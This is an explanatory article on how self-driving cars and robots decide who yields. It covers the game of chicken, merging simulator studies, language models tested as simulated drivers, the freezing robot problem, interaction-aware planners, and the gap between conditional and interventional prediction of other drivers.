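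The car failed to go when the people yielded to it, and then failed to yield after its own long stop had signaled them to cross. In terms of the game of chicken, both sides first yielded and then both went. The adults' wave was an explicit signal, but even a car that ignored it could have avoided the second mistake by treating its own stop as a commitment to wait.

Brown also mentions halts with more trivial causes, such as another driver being slow to enter a four-way stop and a traffic cone being slightly out of place. At the four-way stop, a human driver could have settled who went first with a glance or a gesture, or by starting to move. The self-driving car stopped instead, which Brown found to be the most common response to an unusual situation in the videos.

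Self-driving cars can also mislead other drivers while working as designed. Vice reported on some of Brown's other examples. In one, a self-driving car waiting at a red light kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Human drivers generally leave no such gap there, and another driver took it as an invitation to merge. In another, a Google car crept forward at a four-way stop to show that it was going next, but it moved so little that the other driver didn't notice.

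This evidence can't show how often such failures happen, because enthusiasts choose which drives to film and upload, and awkward encounters make better videos. The cars in the 2023 study also ran software that is now several years old.

Later observations suggest that the problem persists, though they don't give a rate either. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes filming self-driving cars in the United States more recently. At four-way junctions they stopped, took a very long time to decide, and then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, which made them stop again. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same problem of halting in other robots, and that part of the difficulty is that people can't tell whether a halted machine is yielding to them. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework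 for Robotaxi* (2026), one robotaxi user complained that the cars miss conventions such as flashing the headlights to say thanks. Another said that human drivers get ready to move when they see another car's brake lights go off, which makes traffic flow more smoothly.

Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, told Stockholm University that stopping is not always the safe option, because human interaction has no "time-out mode". She argues that a car should be able to accelerate quickly when people are making space for it. That would have spared the family at the kerb 11 seconds of confusion. But the Google car that hit the bus also acted on a prediction that someone was making space for it, and a car that responds faster has less time to detect that such a prediction is wrong.

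## What do merging experiments show about who yields?

Researchers stage the same conflict many times in a simulator to find out how often people yield and why. Several have used a merge as the conflict.

### Merging as a game

*A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) describes merging as a game between the driver on the ramp and the driver already in the lane. The ramp driver can merge or hold back, and the driver in the lane can give way or carry on. Each predicts what the other will do and picks the best action for themselves.

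Later models kept this structure and changed what the drivers want. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, describe one in which the merging driver tries to leave the acceleration lane as soon as it is safe, while the other driver tries to keep a steady speed. Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, added the cost of a crash. If p is the probability that the other driver gives way and v is the merging car's speed, the expected cost of merging is

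(1 − p) × a × v²,

where a is a constant fitted to real merges. This has the same form as the expected loss in the game of chicken, (1 − p)L, except that the loss grows with the merging car's kinetic energy.

According to *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, most of these models assume complete information, meaning that each driver knows what the other stands to gain or lose. They usually also assume that drivers anticipate each other correctly. Kang and Rakha object that real drivers know only what they can see, and that Kita's model holds both cars' speeds constant during the merge. Arbis and Dixit relax the assumption of correct anticipation by treating drivers' expectations as right on average but subject to random error. They fitted their model to 397 encounters on a motorway in Emeryville, California.

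In Kang and Rakha's own model, the drivers play the game repeatedly as they travel along the ramp, and the merging driver can also overtake the other car and merge ahead of it. The model predicted about 86 per cent of drivers' choices correctly. But drivers rarely contest a merge, as Kang and Rakha note, so a score like this is weak evidence of how well a model predicts contested merges.

*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020) gives drivers different levels of aggressiveness in a leader-follower game, where one driver commits first and the other chooses the best response. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) still treats the on-ramp as a classic two-player game in which the automated car has to estimate how willing the other driver is to yield.

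If these models are right, who yields should depend a good deal on what each driver wants. Some models also assume that drivers continuously recalculate their best action. An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested both ideas.

### Two cars and no right of way

For *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink recruited nine pairs of people. Each person in a pair controlled one of two cars with an accelerator and a brake, and watched both cars from above on a screen. The cars came out of tunnels onto two lanes that joined 50 metres further on. The researchers told participants that nobody had the right of way, and asked them to keep to their starting speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated if they strayed from that speed, and a collision delayed them by 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

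The cars started in 11 combinations of position and speed. Each pair drove each combination ten times, for 90 trials per combination and 990 in all. Twenty-eight trials (2.8 per cent) ended in a collision.

The researchers described each car's head start by its projected headway, the distance there would be between the two front bumpers at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. The cars were 4.5 metres long, and the projected headway was shorter than that in every condition, so the cars would collide unless at least one driver reacted.

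They then fitted a regression to the trials without collisions. If P is the probability that the left driver goes first, h is that driver's projected lead in metres and v is that driver's speed advantage in metres per second, then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = −0.32 + 1.15h − 3.41v.

Suppose the left driver has a projected lead of 4 metres and the speeds are equal. The right-hand side is −0.32 + 4.60 = 4.28, so the odds are about 72 to 1 and P is about 99 per cent. With a lead of 2 metres, P falls to about 88 per cent. When neither driver has an advantage, P is 42 per cent, which slightly favours the right driver, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

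The speed term is negative, which means that the faster driver is less likely to go first. People seem to have deferred to whoever was visibly in front, and if a fast car and a slow car are due to reach the merge point together, the fast one must be behind for the whole approach. According to the regression, a driver who is 1 metre per second faster needs about 3 metres of projected lead to make up for it.

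Personality mattered much less than the merging games suggest. In five of the ten conditions where one driver had some advantage, the same driver went first in every completed merge, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, there was only one exception. Differences between pairs showed only when the starting positions and speeds made it less clear who would go first. A driver who doesn't yield may simply have been further ahead, so Siebinga and colleagues warn against the common practice of labelling drivers in recorded traffic "courteous" if they let someone in and "rude" if they don't.

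Yielding here looks more like a convention than a negotiation. In most trials without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they gained control. They had watched both cars approach through the tunnels and had apparently reached compatible conclusions about who would go first before either could act.

But even when it is clear which driver would yield, sometimes neither does. The five conditions in which the merging order was completely predictable still produced 9 collisions in 450 trials. The 99 per cent in the worked example excludes collisions, and there were 3 in 180 trials in the two conditions with a 4-metre lead and equal speeds. A machine that learned only from completed merges would predict the order almost perfectly but miss the risk of collision.

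The researchers also measured conflict resolution time, which runs from the moment the drivers gain control until the first moment when the cars would no longer collide if both kept their current speed. It was typically longest when neither driver had an advantage. In a second regression, the estimated time is 1.6 seconds when the speeds are equal and neither car is ahead. It falls by a quarter of a second for each metre by which the driver who eventually went first was already leading, to about 0.6 seconds with a 4-metre lead.

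### Drivers don't keep recalculating

Participants held the accelerator or brake at one level and then changed it abruptly, which would surprise anyone who models drivers as optimisers. On a graph, their speed followed straight lines with sharp corners.

Many models have the driver continuously minimise a penalty, such as the squared difference between current and desired speed. The best input then changes continuously with speed, so a graph of the input should be a smooth curve. Siebinga and colleagues concluded instead that people look for a plan that is good enough, stick to it until it stops working, and then choose another. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing.

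The graphs contradict the assumption that drivers respond to every small change as it happens, but they don't rule out optimisation altogether. Constantly adjusting a pedal takes effort, so a model that penalised each adjustment might also produce straight lines. Siebinga and colleagues accept that drivers may partly optimise when they choose a new plan.

The delay between one plan and the next matters for an automated car. In the 12-metre merge described earlier, a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds instead of 1 has to slow at about 3.6 metres per second squared rather than 1.6. A planner that assumed a smooth, immediate response would predict gentle braking, but the result would be hard braking or a crash.

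### A car that never yields

The Delft experiment had a person in each car, but in the New York simulator study described earlier, the researchers programmed the car the participant met. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three types they used. The never-yielding car matched the participant's speed and then drove straight through the junction. The always-yielding car slowed down, crept to the edge of the junction and then crossed. The third type used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers, and kept slowing until the network indicated that it was appropriate to go.

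Broaddus and colleagues published the number of trials in which each side went first. Adding up their counts gives the following results for the automated car.

| Automated car went first | Never yields | Imitates people | Always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car had priority | 68 of 71 | 41 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Participant had priority | 70 of 74 | 23 of 75 | 14 of 75 |
| Priority was ambiguous | 47 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 13 of 49 |
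| All trials | 185 of 195 (95%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 48 of 199 (24%) |

The never-yielding car succeeded partly because of how the experiment was designed. It did not slow down to let participants through, so they could go first only by arriving clearly earlier or risking a collision. The 95 per cent figure shows that people usually back down when the other car leaves them little choice, not that they would have chosen to let it go. It also doesn't show whether it is fair for a car to win this way.

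The always-yielding car's 24 per cent is also partly due to its programming. It crept forward without showing whether it would stop, and some participants waited for it. "I just waited there until they eventually went," one said.

The trials with the imitating car are better evidence about ordinary yielding, because that car responded to what participants did. It went first in 55 per cent of trials when it had priority and in 31 per cent when the participant had priority. Most of this difference came from particular layouts. When both vehicles were going straight, the car went first in 18 of 25 trials if it came from the right, which gave it priority under New York's rules, and in 6 of 25 if the participant came from the right. When the vehicle from the right was turning left and the other was going straight, the car went first in 8 of 25 trials in either role.

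The interviews suggest why. Yang and colleagues asked 50 drivers what decides who yields. 46 mentioned who arrived first, 36 mentioned which way the other vehicle was turning, and only 4 mentioned yielding to the right. Most believed that a vehicle turning left should wait for one going straight on, whichever direction it came from. In the layout where the vehicle from the right was turning left, that belief conflicted with the legal rule, and their effects may have cancelled out. The never-yielding car won 70 of 74 times against participants who had priority, but many of those participants may not have known they had it.

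Participants found the imitating car the least stressful of the three and the never-yielding car the most. Twenty called the never-yielding car aggressive and 15 called it reckless. But it made them hesitate less than the always-yielding car did, and one said its firmness made it easy to know what to do. So a car can make it clear who is going first and still be unpleasant to meet, though the imitating car did well on both counts.

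Broaddus and colleagues then fitted "response maps", formulas that predict how hard the participant will accelerate or brake from where both vehicles were over a three-second period ending half a second earlier. In 19 of the 31 groups of trials they analysed, the map showed the expected pattern, with the participant braking as the automated car entered the junction and accelerating as it left. The maps also differed between car types. In one layout, participants braked when the imitating or always-yielding car was passing in front of them but accelerated when it was the never-yielding car, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way in time.

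The maps fit less well than their reported errors may suggest. Pedal inputs ran from −1 to 1, so the mean squared error could be as high as 4, and the researchers were reassured that it was below 1 in every group. But a formula that always predicted no pedal input would also have an error of at most 1. The researchers also sorted the trials by who went first before fitting the maps, so the maps describe how people behave given a certain order and can't predict that order.

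### When people don't know that they are merging with a machine

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested a car that planned its moves by predicting how people would react, which none of the New York cars did. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets merged onto a motorway, or drove along it while another car merged. They believed that another participant was always driving the other car, but in half the trials the driver was a well-known planning program. Each combination of lane and partner had 200 trials.

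By the usual measures, the program did nearly as well as a person. Who went first differed significantly between human and automated partners only when the participant was on the ramp. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 with a human partner. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions, that is weak evidence that the two were equally safe.

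Participants spent longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often at the end of a merge with it. The cars had different colours, and 13 of the 20 participants reported that cars of some colours behaved differently. One described the automated cars as making "abrupt speed changes".

Seven of these 13 people responded by becoming more cautious, for example by leaving more room or letting the other car go ahead. Five tried to get in front. The same odd behaviour can make one driver yield and another speed up, which is a problem for a planner that predicts a single typical response. The researchers had to retune the program for their simulator, so some of the oddness may come from their version of it.

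### Language models as merging drivers

Developers also test automated cars against simulated people, and the results depend on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested two language models as simulated drivers, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both date from the first half of 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. The researchers recreated the Delft merging task and had two copies of the same model drive against each other. Once per simulated second, each copy received a written description of the situation and returned a plan for the next four seconds. Neither model was trained on the task.

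| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 28 of 990 | 0 of 110 | 28 of 110 |
| Effect of each metre of projected lead on the log-odds of going first | +1.11 | +1.11 | +0.50 |
| Effect of each metre per second of extra speed | −3.30 | −0.57 (could be chance) | +2.12 |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

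The figures for people differ slightly from those in the original regression because Mohammad and colleagues did not allow for differences between pairs.

Both models tended to let the car with the projected lead go first, as people do. Neither treated speed as people do, and Gemini reversed the human pattern, with the faster car more likely to go first. Gemini's average gap was almost identical to the human one, but it crashed nine times as often. The average doesn't reflect these crashes because it leaves out trials that ended in a collision.

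o3 has the opposite problem. It never crashed, but both of its cars nearly always changed speed to make room. A pushy automated car tested only against drivers like these could look much safer than it would be among people, who share the work in only about half of merges.

Like people, both models held their acceleration steady for a while before choosing a new one. The set-up may have encouraged this, because each request included the model's previous plan. Without that plan, Gemini lost the steady pattern, while o3 kept it and began to respond to speed differences as people do. Gemini's collision rate fell from 25 to 15 per cent when the instruction to drive like a human was left out, although with only 55 trials that could be chance. Simulated drivers like these need checking against people each time the wording of the request changes, because their behaviour depends so much on it.

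### What simulators leave out

The biggest omission in the Delft experiment is danger. A collision carried only a 20-second penalty. If going first is worth one second to a driver, then under the formula from the game of chicken, going makes sense whenever the other driver is more than 20/21, or about 95 per cent, likely to yield. The threshold is far higher when a real crash is at stake. The low penalty may partly explain why one merge in 35 ended in a collision, a far higher rate than on real motorways. The collision counts can help to compare one condition with another, but they are almost no guide to how often people fail to yield on the road.

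Each Delft participant merged 110 times with the same person and could learn that person's habits, whereas real drivers usually meet as strangers. The participants were also young, with average ages between 25 and 28 in all three human experiments, and many of the drivers in the virtual-reality merging study were students and researchers at Delft.

The participants' view may have biased the results in either direction. A view from above makes it easier to judge the other car's speed. The virtual-reality merging study had no rear-view mirrors, so people had to turn their heads to check on the other car, which some found tiring in the heavy headset.

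Both merging experiments also prevented drivers from moving into the next lane to make room, which is one of the main ways to yield. The drivers Kita studied often did this, but the Delft participants couldn't steer and the virtual motorway had only one lane. There was no other traffic, so nobody had to worry about a car close behind when they braked.

Recordings of real traffic include all of this, but cameras record only where vehicles are, so researchers have to reconstruct speeds and accelerations and can't see how drivers use the pedals. Arbis and Dixit had to smooth their motorway data to remove impossible spikes. They counted a driver as giving way if the car was slowing by at least 0.25 metres per second squared when the merging car drew clear of its front bumper. A driver who was slowing for a queue ahead and had never noticed the merging car would have counted as yielding to it.

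## Why are machines built to count on other people's reactions?

Robots and automated cars traditionally forecast where everyone else was heading and planned to stay out of their way, without counting on anyone to make room. In crowded places, this cautious approach left them stuck or led them to take evasive action that was itself dangerous.

### The freezing robot problem

Once such a robot's surroundings in a crowd become complicated enough, its planning software rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem.

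Poor forecasting looks like the obvious cause. If the software predicts each walker separately, it becomes less certain the further ahead it looks, until the areas where people might be cover the whole room. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect forecasts wouldn't cure the problem. Suppose the software knows exactly where each of n people will walk and treats those paths as fixed. The robot's best path, a, is then the one with the lowest cost

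c(a, z₁, z₂, …, zₙ),

where z₁ to zₙ are the people's paths, and the cost combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Each extra person takes up space and never frees any, so in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains.

Suppose four people, each 50 centimetres wide, walk abreast down a corridor 4 metres wide. If they space themselves evenly, they leave five gaps of 40 centimetres, and a robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through any of them. If the two people on the left move 20 centimetres to the left and the two on the right move 20 centimetres to the right, the middle gap grows to 80 centimetres. People make room for each other like this all the time, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed can't plan for them to do so.

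Trautman considered two ways to include this cooperation. The first is to forecast people's paths given the robot's path, on the assumption that everyone will "give way". Trautman rejected this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The second is to treat the robot as one more walker and forecast everyone's paths together. The software starts with how likely each path is on its own, then multiplies by a factor that makes close encounters unlikely:

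1 − α exp(−d²/2h²).

Here d is the distance between two walkers, α sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets how far apart they are when they start. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination of paths.

The choice of planning method affects who has to move. Suppose a robot and a person are walking straight at each other and must be a metre apart sideways to pass, and the penalty for a detour is the square of its width. If the robot treats the person as a moving obstacle, it moves the whole metre. If it assumes the person will adapt to whatever it does, it goes straight and leaves the person to move the whole metre. If it plans both paths together, each moves half a metre, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0².

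Trautman tested the joint method in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, as part of a study of 488 robot runs. At close to one person per square metre, its most developed version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that didn't expect anyone to make room drove into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

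Counting on cooperation carries little risk in a dining hall, because everyone moves slowly and can stop within a step or two. As the robot approached someone who wasn't making room, it also had time to revise its forecast and go round them. A car merging at motorway speed has far less time to correct a wrong forecast.

### Timid cars on real roads

Early automated cars had a similar problem. Fortune (2015) reported that Google had programmed its cars to stop completely at stop signs and brake for even minor threats, and Urmson admitted that they were "a little more cautious than they need to be". A car that never creeps forward at a four-way stop can repeatedly lose its turn. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reported that by the end of that year, Google had programmed its cars to inch forward to show that they were going next.

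Merging was harder still. In 2014, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University gave members of the US Congress rides in a self-driving Cadillac. At one point, the car had to join a highway and cross three lanes within 137 metres, which takes less than six seconds at 25 metres per second. Its sensors detected the traffic on all sides, but its software couldn't rely on drivers to make room, so the person supervising the car had to take over.

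Google's engineers wanted their cars to drive more like people. "Driving is a social game," the project's principal engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, told Insurance Journal. Two months later, one of the company's cars hit the bus in Mountain View after a manoeuvre Google had copied from human drivers.

### How a planner can include the other driver's response

A more ambitious approach is to predict how a person will respond to each action the car might take, and choose the car's actions accordingly. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a well-known planner of this kind in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016).

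The first step is to work out what the human driver wants. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a reward function, a formula that scores how good a stretch of driving is for the person. It is a weighted sum of scores for staying on the road, keeping to the middle of the lane, making progress, pointing along the road and avoiding other cars.

The researchers estimated the weights from one person's driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the goals that would explain observed behaviour. In this method, the probability of a manoeuvre rises exponentially with its score, so one that scores 2 points more than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The software then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

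The second step is to predict the person's response. Let x be the current positions and speeds of both cars, a the automated car's plan for the next few seconds, and h the human's. Each plan is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands. If Rₕ is the person's total reward over that time, the predicted response is

ĥ(a) = arg max over h of Rₕ(x, a, h).

"Arg max over h" means the value of h that makes the reward largest, so the software holds the car's plan fixed and finds the person's best response to it.

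The third step is to choose the car's plan. If Rₐ is the automated car's own reward, the chosen plan is

â = arg max over a of Rₐ(x, a, ĥ(a)).

To judge any plan, the software must first predict how the person would respond to it. This prediction is itself an optimisation, nested inside the car's own. The car carries out only the first step of the best plan, then observes the new situation and plans again.

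Solving the inner problem afresh for every possible plan would be slow. The software instead calculates how a small change in the car's plan would shift the person's response. At the person's best response, the slope of Rₕ with respect to h is zero, and it must still be zero after the car's plan changes slightly. This gives

dĥ/da = −(∂²Rₕ/∂h²)⁻¹ (∂²Rₕ/∂h∂a).

With this formula, the software can improve the car's plan step by step, almost in real time.

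A simplified merge shows how this leads to reliance on accommodation. Suppose the ego car pulls in d metres ahead of a driver who is travelling at the same speed. The driver would like a gap of 20 metres but dislikes braking. Braking at b metres per second squared for two seconds widens the gap by 2b metres, so the driver's reward might be

Rₕ = −6b² − (20 − d − 2b)².

This is largest when b = (20 − d)/5, so the final gap, d + 2b, is 8 + 0.6d. If the car pulls in one metre closer, the final gap shrinks by only 60 centimetres, because the driver makes up the other 40.

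Suppose the car must end up at least 14 metres ahead of the driver. If it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, it has to pull in 14 metres ahead. If it expects the driver to respond by braking at 2 metres per second squared, it can pull in only 10 metres ahead. But if the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the gap stays at 10 metres, which is less than the car's minimum.

### Why the car gets to lead

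*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) explains that the planner treats driving as a leader-follower game. The car commits to a plan and the person responds to it. In the game of chicken, if the leader commits to going, the follower gets 0 by waiting and loses L by going, so the follower waits and the leader gains g. The leader would get 0 by committing to yield, so it always goes.

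A planner that makes the car the leader assumes that the person will follow, so it picks whichever of the game's two stable outcomes favours the car.

The researchers had practical reasons for this simplification. In the full game, each side reasons about the other's reasoning, which takes too much computation for continuous steering and braking. Sadigh also argues that people don't solve such games in everyday life, and that it isn't clear which stable outcome the software should assume. These reasons support using a simpler model of the person, but they don't show that the person will accept the role of follower.

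### The manoeuvres that nobody programmed

The researchers tested the planner in three situations. In the comparison condition, the car's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the other condition, they added a reward for a particular effect on the person but left the software to work out how to produce it.

| Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | What people did |
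|---|---|---|
| The person slows down | Merged in front of them | Drove more slowly |
| The person moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved over in the intended direction |
| The person goes first at a junction | Backed up slightly | Went first more often |

The manoeuvres therefore came from the optimisation, but the researchers had written the desired effects into the reward. Backing up to let someone through looks like a polite signal, although the software had no representation of communication.

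The car also merged ahead of the person when it was only trying to reach its goal faster. This result is more important for understanding how machines come to rely on people giving way, because nobody had asked the car to make the person brake. It did so because the braking made room for a faster route. A poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues contrasts this with a planner that treats the person as a moving obstacle and merges behind them instead.

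Ten people, all with at least two years of driving experience, then took the place of the simulated driver. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above on a screen. All three effects in the table were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). On average, people moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

Each test used more than a hundred observations, but they all came from the same ten people, so the results are good evidence that the car could influence these drivers and much weaker evidence about drivers in general. The study also tested the car's average effect on drivers, but the designers of a car that relies on someone braking need to know how often people fail to brake.

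### What the planner takes for granted

The predicted response is only as good as four assumptions about the person.

The formula for ĥ(a) takes the car's plan as an input, so it describes a person who sees the car and is fully aware of it. The Honda driver in Tempe thought the lane was empty, so the formula doesn't describe that driver's reaction.

The software also assumes that the person correctly predicts what the car will do over the next few seconds. Sadigh argues that this period is short enough for people to extrapolate. That is reasonable when the car is holding a steady course, but less so when it is about to cut in.

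The planner also predicts that the person will choose a response that is nearly optimal under weights learned from someone else. But the Delft drivers stuck to a plan until it stopped working, and a single set of weights can't describe all the groups of drivers in the Swedish survey.

Finally, the planner assumes that the person won't try to influence the car in return. Real drivers do this when they creep forward or close a gap to keep someone out. Sadigh accepts that the model would work badly against an adversary, but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving.

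Replanning every moment doesn't fully correct these errors. If the driver behind hasn't braked yet, the software recalculates their best response from the new positions and may again predict that they are about to brake. With fixed weights, it can repeat the same wrong prediction until it is too late to pull back.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, addressed part of this problem by having the car test the other driver. It might edge towards a lane or inch into a junction to see whether the person reacts. Suppose the software starts with equal probabilities that a driver is attentive or distracted, and that an attentive driver slows for such a nudge 80 per cent of the time and a distracted one 10 per cent. If the driver slows, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent. The software adds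 a reward for reducing this uncertainty, so the car may nudge even when that doesn't bring it closer to its destination.

Sadigh tested this with eight people, who either concentrated on the road or played a game on a phone. The software identified their state more accurately when the car probed them than when it only watched. But averaged over both versions of the car, the probability it assigned to a driver being attentive was only 66 per cent for attentive drivers and 34 per cent for distracted ones. Those estimates are useful for deciding whether to try a merge, but they are far from the near-certainty a car needs once it can no longer pull back. The car's ordinary reward for safety and progress was also inadequate in some cases, and the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even hit it.

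### From hand-built games to learned forecasts

The 2016 planner handled one human driver, whose goals the researchers had described by hand. Real traffic contains many people, and it is hard to write down everything they care about. Researchers therefore trained neural networks on recorded driving to predict behaviour directly.

Many of these networks made what engineers call passive predictions. They forecast where another vehicle would go based only on what had happened so far, not on what the ego car was about to do. For a driver approaching from behind, such a forecast has to average over the cases where the ego car pulls out and the cases where it doesn't.

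Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, instead trained a model at Waymo to predict what other vehicles will do if one vehicle takes a given action. The model receives a possible future path for that vehicle, the road layout and recent movements, and returns several possible paths for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each path. It can therefore predict that a nearby driver will probably brake if the vehicle pulls out and probably hold speed if it doesn't.

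The training data covered 19 million traffic scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. In 95 per cent of the training examples, the researchers gave the model the path one vehicle went on to take and trained it to predict what the others did. In the rest they left this path out, so the same model could also make passive predictions.

Knowing the first vehicle's path reduced the average error in forecasting the others by about 10 per cent when the researchers weighted each forecast by its probability. The error of the best of the six most likely forecasts fell by only 3 per cent. The model's passive forecasts usually included something close to what happened, so the information mainly improved its estimates of which possibility was most likely. These averages cover all pairs of vehicles in a scene, many of which barely affect each other, so the benefit was probably greater where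 two vehicles were heading for the same space.

The model also measures how much one vehicle affects another by how far the forecast for the second shifts when the first vehicle's path is added. A car with limited computing power could use this to concentrate on the drivers most likely to react to it.

This was a research model and may not reflect what Waymo's cars use today. In 2025, researchers were still testing planners that predict people's reactions, as in the virtual-reality merging study. Passive forecasts are also risky because they ignore the ego car's movements, so they can easily miss a reaction like the one in the Zoox crash, where the other driver stopped for the robotaxi.

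Tolstaya and colleagues use conditional prediction, which forecasts what others will do given that the ego car is observed to follow a certain path. The method requires no theory of what people want, and it can represent a driver who refuses to yield as well as one who makes room. But it learns from paths that drivers chose, sometimes because another driver was already making room, so it can overstate how readily people will yield to a car that simply pulls out.

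## Why do prediction models overstate how readily others will yield?

A conditional model learns what other drivers did when someone chose to merge. A planner must predict what they will do if its own car merges, even when a person would have waited. That requires interventional prediction, which forecasts how others will behave if the planner's car is made to follow a certain path regardless of what they are doing.

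### Seeing a merge and making one

To see how much the two forecasts can differ, suppose that in 100 encounters at a merge, the driver already in the lane is willing to yield in 60. Human drivers on the ramp merge only when they see a cue that the other driver will yield, such as a nod or a slight lift off the accelerator, and the cue is usually right.

| Invented count | Willing to yield | Unwilling | Total |
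|---|---|---|---|
| Human on the ramp sees the cue and merges | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Human on the ramp sees no cue and waits | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An engineer now trains a model on these encounters, but the sensors never recorded the cue. Of the 60 merges, 57 met a willing driver, so the model learns that 95 per cent of drivers yield to a merging car. That is a correct description of those merges. But a car that merges every time, without reading the cue, meets all 100 drivers, and only 60 per cent of them yield:

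P(yield | merge) = 57/60 = 0.95

P(yield | do(merge)) = 60/100 = 0.60.

The "do" marks an action that someone imposes from outside. A human looks at the other driver before deciding to merge, so the human's decision is evidence about that driver, but the machine's decision is not.

Suppose that meeting an unwilling driver forces the car to brake hard and drop back, and that this loss is ten times the gain from going first. The formula from the game of chicken then gives merging a positive expected payoff if more than 10/11 of drivers yield, or about 91 per cent. At 95 per cent, the expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45. At the true 60 per cent, it is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4.

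*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but without the expert's knowledge, learns that opening a box always reveals a prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

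Their correction weights each hidden possibility by how common it is overall, instead of how common it is among cases where the expert acted. In the merge count, 95 per cent of drivers yield when the cue is present and 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent, yield when it is absent. The cue is present in 60 of 100 encounters, so the corrected forecast is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.60. This calculation can only be done if the cue was recorded.

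More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved that even unlimited recordings can't in general reveal an action's effect if something they don't record influenced both the action and the outcome. They also can't reveal the effect of an action that nobody in them took. The human drivers in the count merged in front of only three unwilling drivers, so the model has almost no examples of what happens after such a merge.

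Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, state that for the two kinds of forecast to agree, the recorded action must add no information about the world beyond what the model already has from the preceding seconds. A human driver's decision to merge will often fail that condition. It's unclear from Google's account of the 2016 bus crash whether an error of this kind contributed to the car's forecast.

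### A driver who seems to know the plan

A conditional forecast can be wrong even when the model has every relevant cue at the start. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) point out in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that the model receives the ego car's whole path for the next few seconds and learns to use all of it. It therefore predicts what a driver would do if they knew the plan in advance, but a real driver sees the plan only as the car carries it out.

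In one example, a human driving at 8 metres per second and a robot car travelling at 5 are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. In the simulation, whichever car would arrive sooner at its current speed has priority. At the start that is the human, who would arrive in 1.9 seconds, compared with 3 for the robot car. The robot car then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second.

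With that acceleration, the robot car arrives after 1.75 seconds. A human who held speed would arrive an eighth of a second later. Under the simulation's rule, that human would keep priority for the first three-quarters of a second and would then have only 9 metres left. Stopping in that distance would mean braking at about 3.6 metres per second squared.

Tang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs to compare two forecasts of the next two seconds. For the conditional forecast, they assumed that both cars drove like humans, with some random variation. They gave more weight to runs in which a human in the robot car's place would have been likely to accelerate as the robot planned to. A human who started out slower would seldom accelerate that way unless the other driver was already slowing down. In this forecast, the other driver always yields and the cars never collide.

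The study then simulated what happens when the robot car carries out the plan regardless. Some humans didn't yield, and some runs ended in a collision. Those who did yield began braking much later than the conditional forecast suggested. The study presents these results as histograms, without a crash rate, and the random variation in the simulated driving was large. The example shows that a conditional forecast can hide a danger completely, but not how often this happens on the road.

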